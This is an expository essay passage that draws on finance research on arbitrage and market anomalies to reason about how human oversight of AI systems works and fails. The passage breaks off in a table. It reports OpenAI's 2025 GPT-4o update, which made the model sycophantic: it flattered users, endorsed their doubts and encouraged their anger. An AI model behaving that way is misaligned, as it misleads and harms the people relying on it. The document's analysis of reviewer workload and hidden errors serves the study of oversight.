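Even a trade that is certain to pay off can require money along the way. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts for German bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first and sells the second. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the exchange demands 5,000 marks immediately. The trader will make money only if they can keep meeting such demands until the contracts settle.

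Traders who specialize in arbitrage mostly use other people's money. Their clients often can't judge the strategy, so they judge the results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, an asset has a true value *V*, which the arbitrageurs know and their clients don't. Everyone will learn it in period 3. Before then, pessimistic noise traders spend *V* − *S*<sub>1</sub> on the asset in period 1 and *V* − *S*<sub>2</sub> in period 2. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it:

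*p*<sub>1</sub> = *V* − *S*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>1</sub>

*p*<sub>2</sub> = *V* − *S*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>.

*D*<sub>1</sub> is what the arbitrageurs invest in period 1, out of the *F*<sub>1</sub> they manage. If the noise traders become more pessimistic, the arbitrageurs put everything they still have, *F*<sub>2</sub>, into the asset in period 2. How much they have depends on their clients:

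*F*<sub>2</sub> = *F*<sub>1</sub> − *aD*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>).

The number *a* measures how strongly clients react to losses. At *a* = 1, the arbitrageurs lose only what the investment lost. Above 1, clients also withdraw money.

Suppose *V* = 1, *S*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, *S*<sub>2</sub> = 0.4 and *F*<sub>1</sub> = *D*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2. The first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The noise traders then cut their spending by 0.1. Solving the other two equations together gives these results.

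| *a* | Price in period 2 | Money still managed | Units of the asset held | Return from holding until period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

When clients withdraw money, the arbitrageurs have to sell, which lowers the price and adds to the losses that made the clients leave. At *a* = 3, the arbitrageurs have no money left just when the asset offers a guaranteed return of 67%. In earlier models, by contrast, arbitrageurs usually bet more as the mispricing grows.

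The table assumes that the arbitrageurs invest everything at the start. That makes sense only if they think a further fall is unlikely, with a probability below about one in six at *a* = 3. If they think it is more likely, they keep some cash in reserve, so the possibility of losing clients weakens arbitrage and lowers the first price before any client has left. In Shleifer and Vishny's example with *a* = 1.2 and even odds of a further fall, the first price is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

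The clients are being reasonable, because a loss could mean either that the noise traders have become more pessimistic, which is a reason to invest more, or that the manager is incompetent. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of value investing, which means buying shares that are cheap relative to measures such as a company's assets. Over one year, this strategy had beaten the S&P 500 index only about 60% of the time. If each year is independent, a manager following it will trail the index two years in a row about one time in six. If a client initially thought the manager was equally likely to be using this strategy or just guessing, those two years should lower the client's estimate that the manager is using it from 50% to 39%.

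Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Value investors bought as the shares fell, lost most of the money they managed as prices kept falling, and had to sell. The shares then recovered strongly, but many of the funds hadn't lasted long enough to benefit.

Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge several of the model's limits. Clients may take time to withdraw, a diversified fund may have gains elsewhere, and traders with fresh money may step in. If the price partly recovers in period 2, clients who respond strongly to results will add money and speed up the correction. Shleifer and Vishny therefore draw no general conclusion about whether such clients make markets less efficient. They claim only that arbitrage can fail in extreme conditions, when prices are far from fundamental value and arbitrageurs have already invested all they have.

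### Royal Dutch and Shell

Finance rarely has a reliable ground truth for prices, but companies with two sets of shares come close to providing one. Royal Dutch, in the Netherlands, and Shell, in Britain, combined their businesses in 1907 and divided the cash in a fixed ratio, so their shares should have traded in a fixed ratio too. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) reports that prices deviated from that ratio by an average of 10% between 1980 and 2002, and by as much as 36% in one direction and 20% in the other.

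De Jong and colleagues studied all 12 such pairs that existed for at least a year during that period. They simulated a trader who bought the cheaper share and shorted the more expensive one whenever the gap exceeded 10%, then closed the position when the gap fell below 5%. After trading costs, the results depended heavily on how long the trader could wait.

| Longest holding time | Positions | Positions that lost money |
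|---|---|---|
| One month | 288 | 140 |
| Three months | 184 | 57 |
| One year | 127 | 11 |
| No limit | 112 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is less informative than the other rows, because a trader with no time limit closed a position only after the gap had narrowed, and the study left out positions that were still open at the end. A trader who had only a month still lost money almost half the time after correctly identifying a large error and predicting its direction. For Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, the gap widened from 10% in January 1980 to 39% in August 1981 and didn't fall below 5% until May 1983.

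Some pairs later announced plans to merge their two sets of shares, which gave traders the settlement date they had lacked. The price gap at Dexia, a French-Belgian pair, fell from 9.2% to 0.1% in one day. At Zurich, a Swiss-British insurer, it fell from 8.3% to 0.3% in two days. Of the six mergers that de Jong and colleagues examined, only ABB's left a large gap after the first day, and a special payment to one group of shareholders explains the direction of the remaining gap. The speed suggests that traders already knew about these errors and had been waiting for a date.

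The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had bet on the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* describes it as a highly skilled fund whose leaders included the finance theorists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes. In August and September 1998, price movements drove it to the brink of bankruptcy, and a group of major banks rescued it. According to the encyclopedia article *Long Term Capital Management*, losses on other positions forced the fund to give up its bet on Royal Dutch and Shell when the gap had widened to about 22%. The fund may well have been right about these shares.

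### Funds that clients cannot leave quickly

Many hedge funds restrict withdrawals by requiring notice, allowing them only on certain dates or locking up new money for a year. *Overcoming limits of arbitrage* (Hombert and Thesmar, 2014) extends Shleifer and Vishny's model so that funds can choose this kind of protection in return for lower fees, then compares hedge funds using data from 1994 to 2007.

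After a bad year, clients of funds with short withdrawal periods took out about 13% of the money. Clients of funds with combined notice and withdrawal periods of at least three months took out a little under 10%. The funds with these longer periods also recovered 5.3 percentage points more in the following year. After a very good year, longer periods made no clear difference. This fits the theory, because managers whose funds have just done well have little reason to fear withdrawals.

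A fund would not necessarily gain 5.3 points by adopting these rules, because in Hombert and Thesmar's model the funds that choose protection trade in markets where prices can fall furthest, and those prices also have the most room to recover. The protection is also limited, since the average dollar in these hedge funds was secure for only about three months, or eight and a half months in funds with a lockup, while the gap at Unilever took more than three years to close.

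Shleifer and Vishny point out that stronger protection against withdrawals, which stops clients from leaving a good manager after a bad year, also stops them from leaving a bad manager. They think this is why long restrictions on withdrawals are uncommon.

### Overseers who are right but not believed

Like a fund manager, an overseer usually depends on other people's confidence. The decision-makers who can act on an objection may not understand it, so they judge it by other signs, such as user ratings or the system's past performance. If those signs favor the system, the decision-makers may overrule a correct objection. If this happens often enough, the overseer may lose influence before anyone learns that the objections were correct.

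OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company overruled its own testers' concerns. In April 2025 it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users and finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people by flattering them, endorsing their doubts and encouraging their anger. By April 27 the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers.

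The testers were right that something was wrong, but according to OpenAI, none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so readers can't tell whether their unease was a reliable signal or whether ignoring it was a reasonable decision that went badly.

The case also isn't an example of overseers losing influence. The truth came out within three days, and the testers gained influence when OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases based on such judgments even when the measurements looked good. The case provides no evidence about whether overseers lose influence when the truth takes months or years to emerge. The finance models offer only an analogy for that situation.

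Noise traders help explain why the users' ratings were misleading. In De Long and colleagues' model, they affect prices only because they make the same mistake at the same time. Shared mistakes matter for raters too. If each of 101 raters is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if most people like flattery, asking more of them doesn't help. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes probably made the sycophancy worse. It used the same kind of feedback to judge the result, so its test was poorly suited to catching the error.

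Unreliable raters can also make a good overseer look bad. Suppose that 80% of an overseer's objections are correct, but raters uphold only 40% of the correct ones and 20% of the mistaken ones. They will uphold 36% of this overseer's objections on average, compared with about 20% for someone who objects at random to a system that is right 98% of the time. After ten objections, there is almost a one-in-four chance that the good overseer has had two or fewer upheld, which is no better than the random objector's average. An employer who sees only these results could reasonably conclude that the overseer has no skill, just as clients do with a good fund manager after two bad years.

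How long it takes to learn the truth probably matters as much for overseers as for traders. An objection to a proof can be settled quickly if someone can write the disputed step in Lean, but an objection to a medical recommendation or a research plan may take years, and the overseer's reputation has to last that long. An organization could shorten the wait by fixing a date for an independent check of disputed outputs, much as the merger announcements did for the twin shares. It could also give overseers a fixed term, or let them block releases regardless of how their recent objections turned out. That would protect bad overseers along with good ones, and the organization, unlike a hedge fund's client, would also lose the use of every sound output they blocked.

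The downward spiral in Shleifer and Vishny's model is harder to apply to AI oversight. Arbitrageurs who lose clients have to sell, which makes the mispricing larger, whereas dismissing an overseer doesn't change the system's existing answers. Dismissal could make later versions worse if the company then trained them on outputs that the overseer would have rejected. The sycophancy case provides no evidence of this, because OpenAI reversed the update within days.

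## The costs of looking for errors and of acting on them

Noise trader risk and impatient clients can stop traders from correcting an error they already know about. Traders also have to find the error, which takes time and money, and then pay to act on it. This time and expense would let some errors persist even if every client were patient.

### Why some error has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that a market can't be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it. But without research, prices couldn't absorb new information, and the first person to do some could make a lot of money. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to cover the research costs of the people who correct them.

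In their model, the return on a risky asset has two parts. Any trader can learn the first by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can learn the second in advance. Traders who don't pay can still learn something from the price, because informed traders push it up when they expect a good return. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may only mean that few shares are for sale.

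As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and there is less reason to pay. The number of informed traders settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. The share of the variation in the purchasable information that the price then fails to reveal is

(*e*<sup>2*ac*</sup> − 1)/*n*,

where *a* measures the traders' dislike of risk and *n* is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. If *n* = 1 and *ac* = 0.05, the price hides about 11%. Doubling the cost of information raises this to 22%.

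The randomness of supply doesn't appear in the formula. It makes the information harder to infer from the price, but that makes the information more valuable, so more traders buy it and their trades cancel the effect. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove such exact results only for one kind of risk aversion and for normally distributed returns, but the paradox is more general.

Traders profit from the errors they find, so a market with more errors attracts more people to look for them. But most overseers receive a salary or do the checking on top of their other work, so an organization has to decide how much checking to pay for. It may be tempted to stop if the reviewers rarely find anything, and it might then not notice if the system got worse.

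### What arbitrageurs pay to act

Besides noise trader risk and the loss of clients, Gromb and Vayanos list three costs that arbitrageurs face.

A trader who acts on a pricing error faces fundamental risk, the chance that the asset's own payments turn out differently than expected. A trader who shorts an overpriced oil company can reduce this risk by buying shares in another oil company, so that news about the oil price affects both positions equally. This hedge leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two assets' payments, so 19% remains even at a correlation of 0.9. Errors are therefore more likely to last in assets that have no close substitute.

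Selling short also costs money, because the trader has to borrow the asset. This cost deters traders only from correcting prices that are too high. If borrowing a share costs $3, its price can stay up to $3 above that of an identical share, because shorting it to close a smaller gap would lose money.

Lenders also require collateral. Suppose two assets will make identical payments, which could be up to $20 more or less than expected. A trader who buys one and shorts the other has no overall risk. But if lenders treat the two positions separately, the trader has to put up $20 for each. Arbitrageurs would then need $40 million of their own to meet noise traders' demand for a million shares at the correct price. If they have less, the pricing error can remain even though correcting it is riskless.

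### Palm and 3Com

On March 2, 2000, the networking company 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares per 3Com share. A 3Com share was a claim on those 1.525 Palm shares plus a part of the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Since a share can't be worth less than zero, a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

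Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so 3Com should have cost at least $145. Instead, 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. These prices valued the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, note that "any investor who can multiply by 1.5" could see the mispricing. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed it the next day, but it lasted 47 trading days.

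A trader could profit without knowing what Palm was worth by buying 100 shares of 3Com, shorting about 150 of Palm and waiting for 3Com to hand over its Palm shares. 3Com might have cancelled the plan, but Lamont and Thaler think that risk was small. They attribute the delay to a shortage of Palm shares to borrow. 3Com still owned most of the shares and had legal and tax reasons not to lend them. Individuals owned many of the others, and their shares are less likely to reach the lending market. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock generally agreed not to lend it immediately after the sale.

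By mid-March, short sellers had sold only 19% of the publicly traded shares. They had sold 45% a month later and 148% by July, which was possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The price gap shrank as these sales added to the supply of shares. It closed when the tax authority approved the plan and 3Com announced a date, much as merger dates closed the gaps between twin shares.

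Option prices show how much the shortage mattered. By buying one option and selling another, a trader can make the same bet as a short seller without borrowing any shares. On March 17, traders who did this with options expiring in November were in effect selling Palm at about $39, while the share itself cost $55.25. Lamont and Thaler also calculated the value of the rest of 3Com that day. They got $1.56 a share using the Palm price implied by six-month options, and minus $16.26 using Palm's actual share price. The higher value was still suspiciously low, but it was no longer negative. A few times the option prices did allow a profit, and Lamont made money from them.

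Lamont and Thaler found a clear contradiction of this kind in six of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000. On paper, buying the parent company and shorting the subsidiary earned about 10% a month, but most traders probably couldn't have borrowed enough of the subsidiary's shares to do it. Palm shares, like the houses in Yudkowsky's imaginary town, were visibly overpriced, but almost nobody could profit from knowing it.

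Scarce shares only partly explain such cases. Franzoni's lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage* (2026) summarize a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 cases in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in another. In about 30% of them, the prices never came back into line, for example because another company took over one of the two. When the gap closed, it took 236 days on average and 2,796 days in one case. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about whether the strategy was profitable deterred traders more than any other cost. Palm had a planned settlement, so its traders faced less of this uncertainty than most.

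An overseer can also find an error quickly but need much longer to act on it. A reviewer may see in a minute that two figures in a research report contradict each other, but finding out which is wrong could mean repeating a month of experiments.

### What costs leave of 204 anomalies

Palm was an extreme case. Chen and Velikov (2022), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated what a trader could expect to earn from 204 published anomalies. For each one, they simulated buying the shares the pattern favored and shorting the ones it didn't.

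Over the periods the original researchers studied, these portfolios earned an average of 68 basis points a month. A basis point is one hundredth of one percent, so this is $6,800 on a million dollars. Chen and Velikov then subtracted trading costs, charging half the gap between buying and selling prices whenever a portfolio changed. That left 44 basis points, even though they had looked for cheaper ways to trade. The average after trading costs fell to 9 basis points when they counted only the months after publication. It fell to 4, or $400 on a million dollars, when they also excluded the months before 2006, because electronic trading had changed the market by then. Borrowing the shares to short typically costs another 10 to 20 basis points a month, which would probably turn the profit into a loss.

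Choosing the strongest anomalies doesn't help much. In the original data, an anomaly that beat 90% of the others earned 91 basis points a month after trading costs. Chen and Velikov estimate that it would now earn around 10 basis points at best. Portfolios that combined many anomalies earned as much as 180 basis points a month after trading costs before 2006, but only about 20 afterwards. Luck can account for most of the differences between anomalies in the recent data. Only 7% of anomalies had average returns more than two standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

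Trading costs alone removed only about a third of the original return. The rest disappeared after publication and in the newer data. Chen and Velikov don't conclude that all the profits are gone. They cite Grossman and Stiglitz on why that would be impossible, and mention a more complex model that earned 210 basis points a month after costs between 1991 and 2014. However, that model traded the shares of very small companies, and many of those years came before 2006. For the average anomaly, the remaining return is smaller than the borrowing fees that the estimate leaves out, so the pattern may still be real without being an exploitable error.

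### When a check pays

An overseer can do a similar calculation before looking at any output. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Catching an error avoids harm *H*, a false alarm costs *L*, and checking one output costs *c*. Checking pays when

*qdH* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fL*.

The left side is the product of the error rate, the detection rate and the harm avoided. The right side is the cost of checking plus the expected cost of false alarms.

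Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. Each check takes 15 minutes, and each false alarm wastes two hours. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs as the system improves. The last column gives the harm, in hours of work, that an average error must do for checking to be worthwhile.

| Error rate | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Harm needed |
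|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 4 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 44 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 437 hours |

The errors are equally easy to spot in every row, but the better system is harder to supervise. Most flags are right at a 10% error rate, but at 0.1% the reviewer has to investigate about 63 flags for each real error. A reviewer who learns that nearly every flag is a false alarm may start to dismiss them all, including the eight that are right.

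The better system can be safer even though it is harder to supervise. Checking misses 200 errors from the system with a 10% error rate, while the one with a 0.1% rate makes only ten errors even if nobody checks it. The worse system would be safer only if the better one's errors did, on average, more than 20 times as much harm. This could happen if people trusted the better system with much more important work.

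As with the suspected chess moves, reducing false alarms helps most. At a 0.1% error rate, a check that caught every error would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.6% to 2%. A second reviewer could instead check only the 508 flagged outputs. If this reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 20% of the flags that both uphold will be correct, but together they will confirm only 64% of the errors. The second review will remove fewer false alarms if both reviewers tend to suspect the same error-free outputs.

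An organization can also check only a sample of the work, but finding rare failures requires a large sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question AI developers about work they have approved, to see whether they understand it. If a quarter of the work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. The same formula gives about 4,600 for a failure rate of 0.1%. Auditors can reduce the number by concentrating on risky work, if they can identify it.

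### How reviewers' attention holds up

The table assumes that the detection rate stays at 80% however much there is to check. Suppose the number of outputs doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the reviewers get no more time, and their detection rate falls to 60%. At a 10% error rate, they would miss 80 errors instead of 20. The number of missed errors would quadruple even though the system's error rate hadn't changed.

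Most of the recent evidence on reviewers' workload comes from software. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had almost reached that goal, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

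The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which is evidence against a large drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention. But these measures count only errors that somebody noticed, and a rare but serious error would barely change them.

Reviewers also seem to become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source projects. They approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in these projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog.

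Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers who merely trusted the AI more would have kept inspecting its code as closely. That argument is weak because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and under the cost rule, reviewers should spend less time on each change as errors become rarer. The AI tools were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code had improved, so their data can't distinguish careless reviewers from those who sensibly spent less time on better code.

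*Comprehension Audits* found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for these pull requests, and to 36% for those with signs of AI use. Some of the pull requests without such signs probably contained AI-written code too, since developers don't always disclose it. Counting how many pull requests received a review would not have shown most of this decline.

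In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 3.4 times as many developers agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers a major problem. Such changes take little work to submit, but a reviewer has to read them to find out that they are poor.

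None of this evidence directly measures the detection rate. An organization could measure it by planting known errors among the changes awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would also have to give reviewers time to look for errors. One developer interviewed for *Level Up!* said that code reviewing is "not factored into anything," and another said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." The company that He and colleagues studied had set its target in merged pull requests, a number that rises when reviewers approve changes quickly, whether or not they have read them.

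## What happens to an error after it is discovered

The anomalies that Chen and Velikov studied lost more of their return after publication than to trading costs. The loss after publication matters more for oversight because it shows what can happen to an error once other people know about it. Economists disagree about why returns fell after publication, partly because they disagree about what the anomalies were.

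### Accident, risk or mispricing

An anomaly can be a statistical accident, a fair reward for risk or a real mispricing. Accidents are easy to find, since someone who tests 200 useless patterns will get about ten that pass the usual 5% test by luck. If the pattern is a reward for risk, nobody has made a mistake. For example, shares in small companies may earn more because small companies are more likely to fail in a recession, when shareholders can least afford the loss.

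Past returns alone can't show whether a share's return reflects risk or mispricing. A share that pays $5 a year and trades at $40 earns its buyers 12.5%. That price is too low if investors should require only 10%, but exactly right if the share is risky enough that they should require 12.5%.

Anyone who calls a price wrong must assume a standard for the right price, so when a price fails a test, the standard may be at fault. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and it has been familiar since Eugene Fama's work in 1970. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) point out in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* that the usual tests can reject particular theories of risk but never all of them. They also read the original papers behind 199 anomalies to see which explanation each gave. The papers attributed 59% of the anomalies to mispricing and 18% to risk, and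 left the rest open. These percentages reflect the original researchers' opinions, and those researchers faced the joint hypothesis problem too.

Publication can partly help distinguish three explanations for a pattern in investment returns. If the pattern is a reward for risk, it should persist after publication, because investors who read about it have no reason to change what they hold. If it is an accident, it should disappear in new data, whether or not anyone has published it. If it is a mispricing, it should last until enough traders learn of it.

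### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, applied this reasoning to 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. The average monthly return was 0.582% in the years that the original researchers had studied, 0.402% between the end of those years and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

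Their main estimates come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. The estimated decline is 0.150 percentage points before publication and 0.337 after it, or 26% and 58% of the original return. Simple averages would give 31% and 55%. The table compares these declines with what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | Change once the original data end | Change after publication |
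|---|---|---|
| All accident | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| All reward for risk | 0 | 0 |
| All mispricing, which traders fully correct after publication | 0 | −0.582 |
| Measured | −0.150 | −0.337 |

No single explanation fits, because McLean and Pontiff rejected both the hypothesis that the returns vanished after publication and the hypothesis that they didn't change.

The 26% is an upper bound on the part that was accidental. Accidents don't carry over into new data, so their whole contribution should be gone by the middle period. But the 26% may also include some correction of real mispricings by traders, since drafts typically appeared online about a year before journal publication and trading in the relevant shares had already picked up. Subtracting 26 from 58 leaves at least 32 points for the effect of publication.

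These bounds are imprecise. The middle period lasted under five years on average, and the standard error of the 0.150 estimate is 0.077, so the data are compatible with an accidental share anywhere from about zero to about half. Returns hardly fell in the first year after the original data ended, which hints at a smaller share, because any accidental part should have disappeared at once. However, McLean and Pontiff warn against reading too much into single years.

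Other evidence suggests that traders were responding to the research. Short sellers bet more heavily against shares with low predicted returns, and the gap in short selling between these and shares with high predicted returns roughly tripled after publication. After publication, a predictor's returns also almost stopped moving with those of unpublished predictors and began moving with those of published ones, as one would expect if the same funds were trading the whole set. Trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced all the returns. But when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, which removes any trend common to all predictors, the decline after publication was still 53%.

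If costs limit correction, anomalies in shares that are expensive to trade should last longer. McLean and Pontiff found that anomalies in such shares earned higher returns after publication, most clearly in shares with large price swings that a trader can't hedge by betting on the market or the industry. However, those anomalies had also earned more before publication, and their returns fell by about as much as the others' did. Only one of the six cost measures, the dollar value of trading, showed a significantly slower decline where trading was harder. The study is therefore stronger evidence that errors stay larger when they are expensive to correct than that they shrink more slowly.

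### The dispute over why anomalies decay

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to chance. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's return divided by how much that return fluctuates, fell by 43% on average after publication. They then looked for features that could have predicted which strategies' ratios would fall most.

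The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences. Each later year added about five percentage points to a strategy's loss. Signs of overfitting (tailoring a formula to the quirks of one set of data) explained another 15%. Strategies lost more if their formulas took more steps to calculate, or if a few shares had produced much of the original profit. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy explained almost nothing more.

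Publication year fits both explanations, as Falck and colleagues say. Later researchers may have had to search harder for new patterns and so found more flukes, but hedge funds had also grown and could react faster. These results are also hard to compare with McLean and Pontiff's, because Falck and colleagues explain why some strategies decayed more than others, not why the average strategy decayed. If traders had removed exactly 30% of every strategy's return, they would have caused a large part of the average decline but none of the differences between strategies.

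Chen and colleagues tested the role of publication more directly by creating anomalies that nobody had published. They used a computer to build 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without any theory to guide the choice. For each published predictor, they picked ratios that had looked statistically significant over the same years. The published predictors later kept 53% of their original returns, compared with 51% for the computer-generated ratios.

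The mined ratios decayed just as much without being published, which is evidence against the view that publication itself causes the decay. But publication may still explain the decay, because many of the mined ratios resembled published predictors. They included several themes already in the journals, such as low returns at companies that invest heavily or issue new shares. Traders acting on the published version would have moved the prices of many of the same shares.

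The result is also evidence against the view that anomalies are mostly accidents, since half of those a computer found by blind search persisted. The strongest themes in data from 1963 to 1980 kept their full return on average between 1981 and 2004, then earned about 40% of it after 2004. An accident would not have lasted 24 years and then faded. It seems the patterns were real, and traders with better technology or better information later removed much of the return.

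Ivković and Zekhnini (2026), in *Publication Effect*, studied when prices move for 34 anomalies based on company accounts, using the dates on which each company released the relevant figures. Before an anomaly was published, the shares it favored beat those it disfavored by about 0.19% in the three days around the release and then kept gaining slowly for months. After publication, they gained about 0.67% in those three days and little more later. Anyone who waited and traded on the anomaly in the usual way earned much less, because the price had already moved.

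Chance alone can't explain this, since the reaction to the news grew stronger in data that the original researchers had never examined. Risk is also an unlikely explanation, because the shares' exposure to the standard risk factors barely changed. The figures predicted the next quarter's earnings about as well as before. Ivković and Zekhnini think investors learned from publication which of thousands of possible ratios were worth watching, which made the information easier to find. Markets also generally became faster over these years, which may account for part of the change.

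### Where anomalies survive

*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026), the most recent broad count, separates about 200 anomalies by period and company size. The group of larger companies makes up 90% of the stock market's total value. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs, in basis points.

| | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
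| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

The return fell by 60% among all shares and by 73% among larger companies. The remaining return comes mostly from small companies, which few analysts follow and whose shares are expensive to trade. One would expect errors to go uncorrected there because correcting them costs too much.

A few anomalies still seemed to do well among larger companies, with the best earning 66 basis points a month. Chen and Welch checked whether this could be luck. If no anomaly had any true return, the anomalies' *t*-statistics (average return divided by its standard error) would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it (0.09/1.09) reflected real differences. The best anomaly would therefore be expected to earn about 6 basis points a month in future, or 13 if we assume that the anomalies share a small positive average.

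Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real and that traders have since removed most of the profit among larger companies. Splitting the data at 2005 doesn't let them separate the effect of publication from the effect of cheaper and faster trading. Their test for luck covers only the returns after 2005, so it can't show whether the original discoveries were due to luck.

Cost may not be the only reason that some anomalies survive. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, point out that an investor who reads about an anomaly also has to decide how much to bet on it. Across the 177 anomalies they studied, an investor who knew the right amount in hindsight could have used the average anomaly to do better than holding the whole market, but the benefit was close to zero when the amount was estimated from data available at publication. Investors could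 still profit by combining many anomalies, but uncertainty makes them bet cautiously, so they don't eliminate the mispricing. An overseer who knows that a model tends to be overconfident, but not by how much, can be in the same position.

### False finds, repairs and survivors in AI systems

Some reported errors in AI systems are not real errors. For example, the objection to OpenAI's proof about entangled games was mistaken because it addressed a corrupted formula. Developers correct other errors by retraining the model or adding a check. Others survive because detecting them takes a lot of resources, as with the anomalies in small companies.

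The joint hypothesis problem applies here too. Suppose a medical model recommends a longer course of treatment than the guideline. A reviewer can call this an error only by assuming that the guideline strikes the right balance between relapse and side effects. If the model's balance is better, the reviewer's standard needs correcting instead. For a program with a complete specification, or a proof that a computer can check, the standard is much less in doubt.

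An overseer could use McLean and Pontiff's three periods to distinguish errors that only appeared to exist from errors that were later fixed. Suppose a reviewer checks 30 kinds of question and finds that a model gets 12% of date calculations wrong, compared with 4% of everything else. Because the reviewer searched 30 categories, some of this 8-point excess may be luck. Suppose the excess is then 6 points on new questions to the same version of the model, and 2 points after the developer retrains it. In that case, a quarter of the original excess was luck, retraining removed half, and a quarter remains. Unlike a market, a model can stay unchanged between the first two measurements, so the first drop estimates the part due to luck directly instead of setting an upper bound on it.

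Correcting errors after review works only for errors that the reviewer can recognize. Suppose a system makes 100 errors on a fixed set of tasks, and reviewers can see 80 of them. In each round, the developer corrects half of the visible errors and none of the 20 hidden ones.

| Rounds of correction | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
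| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 80% |

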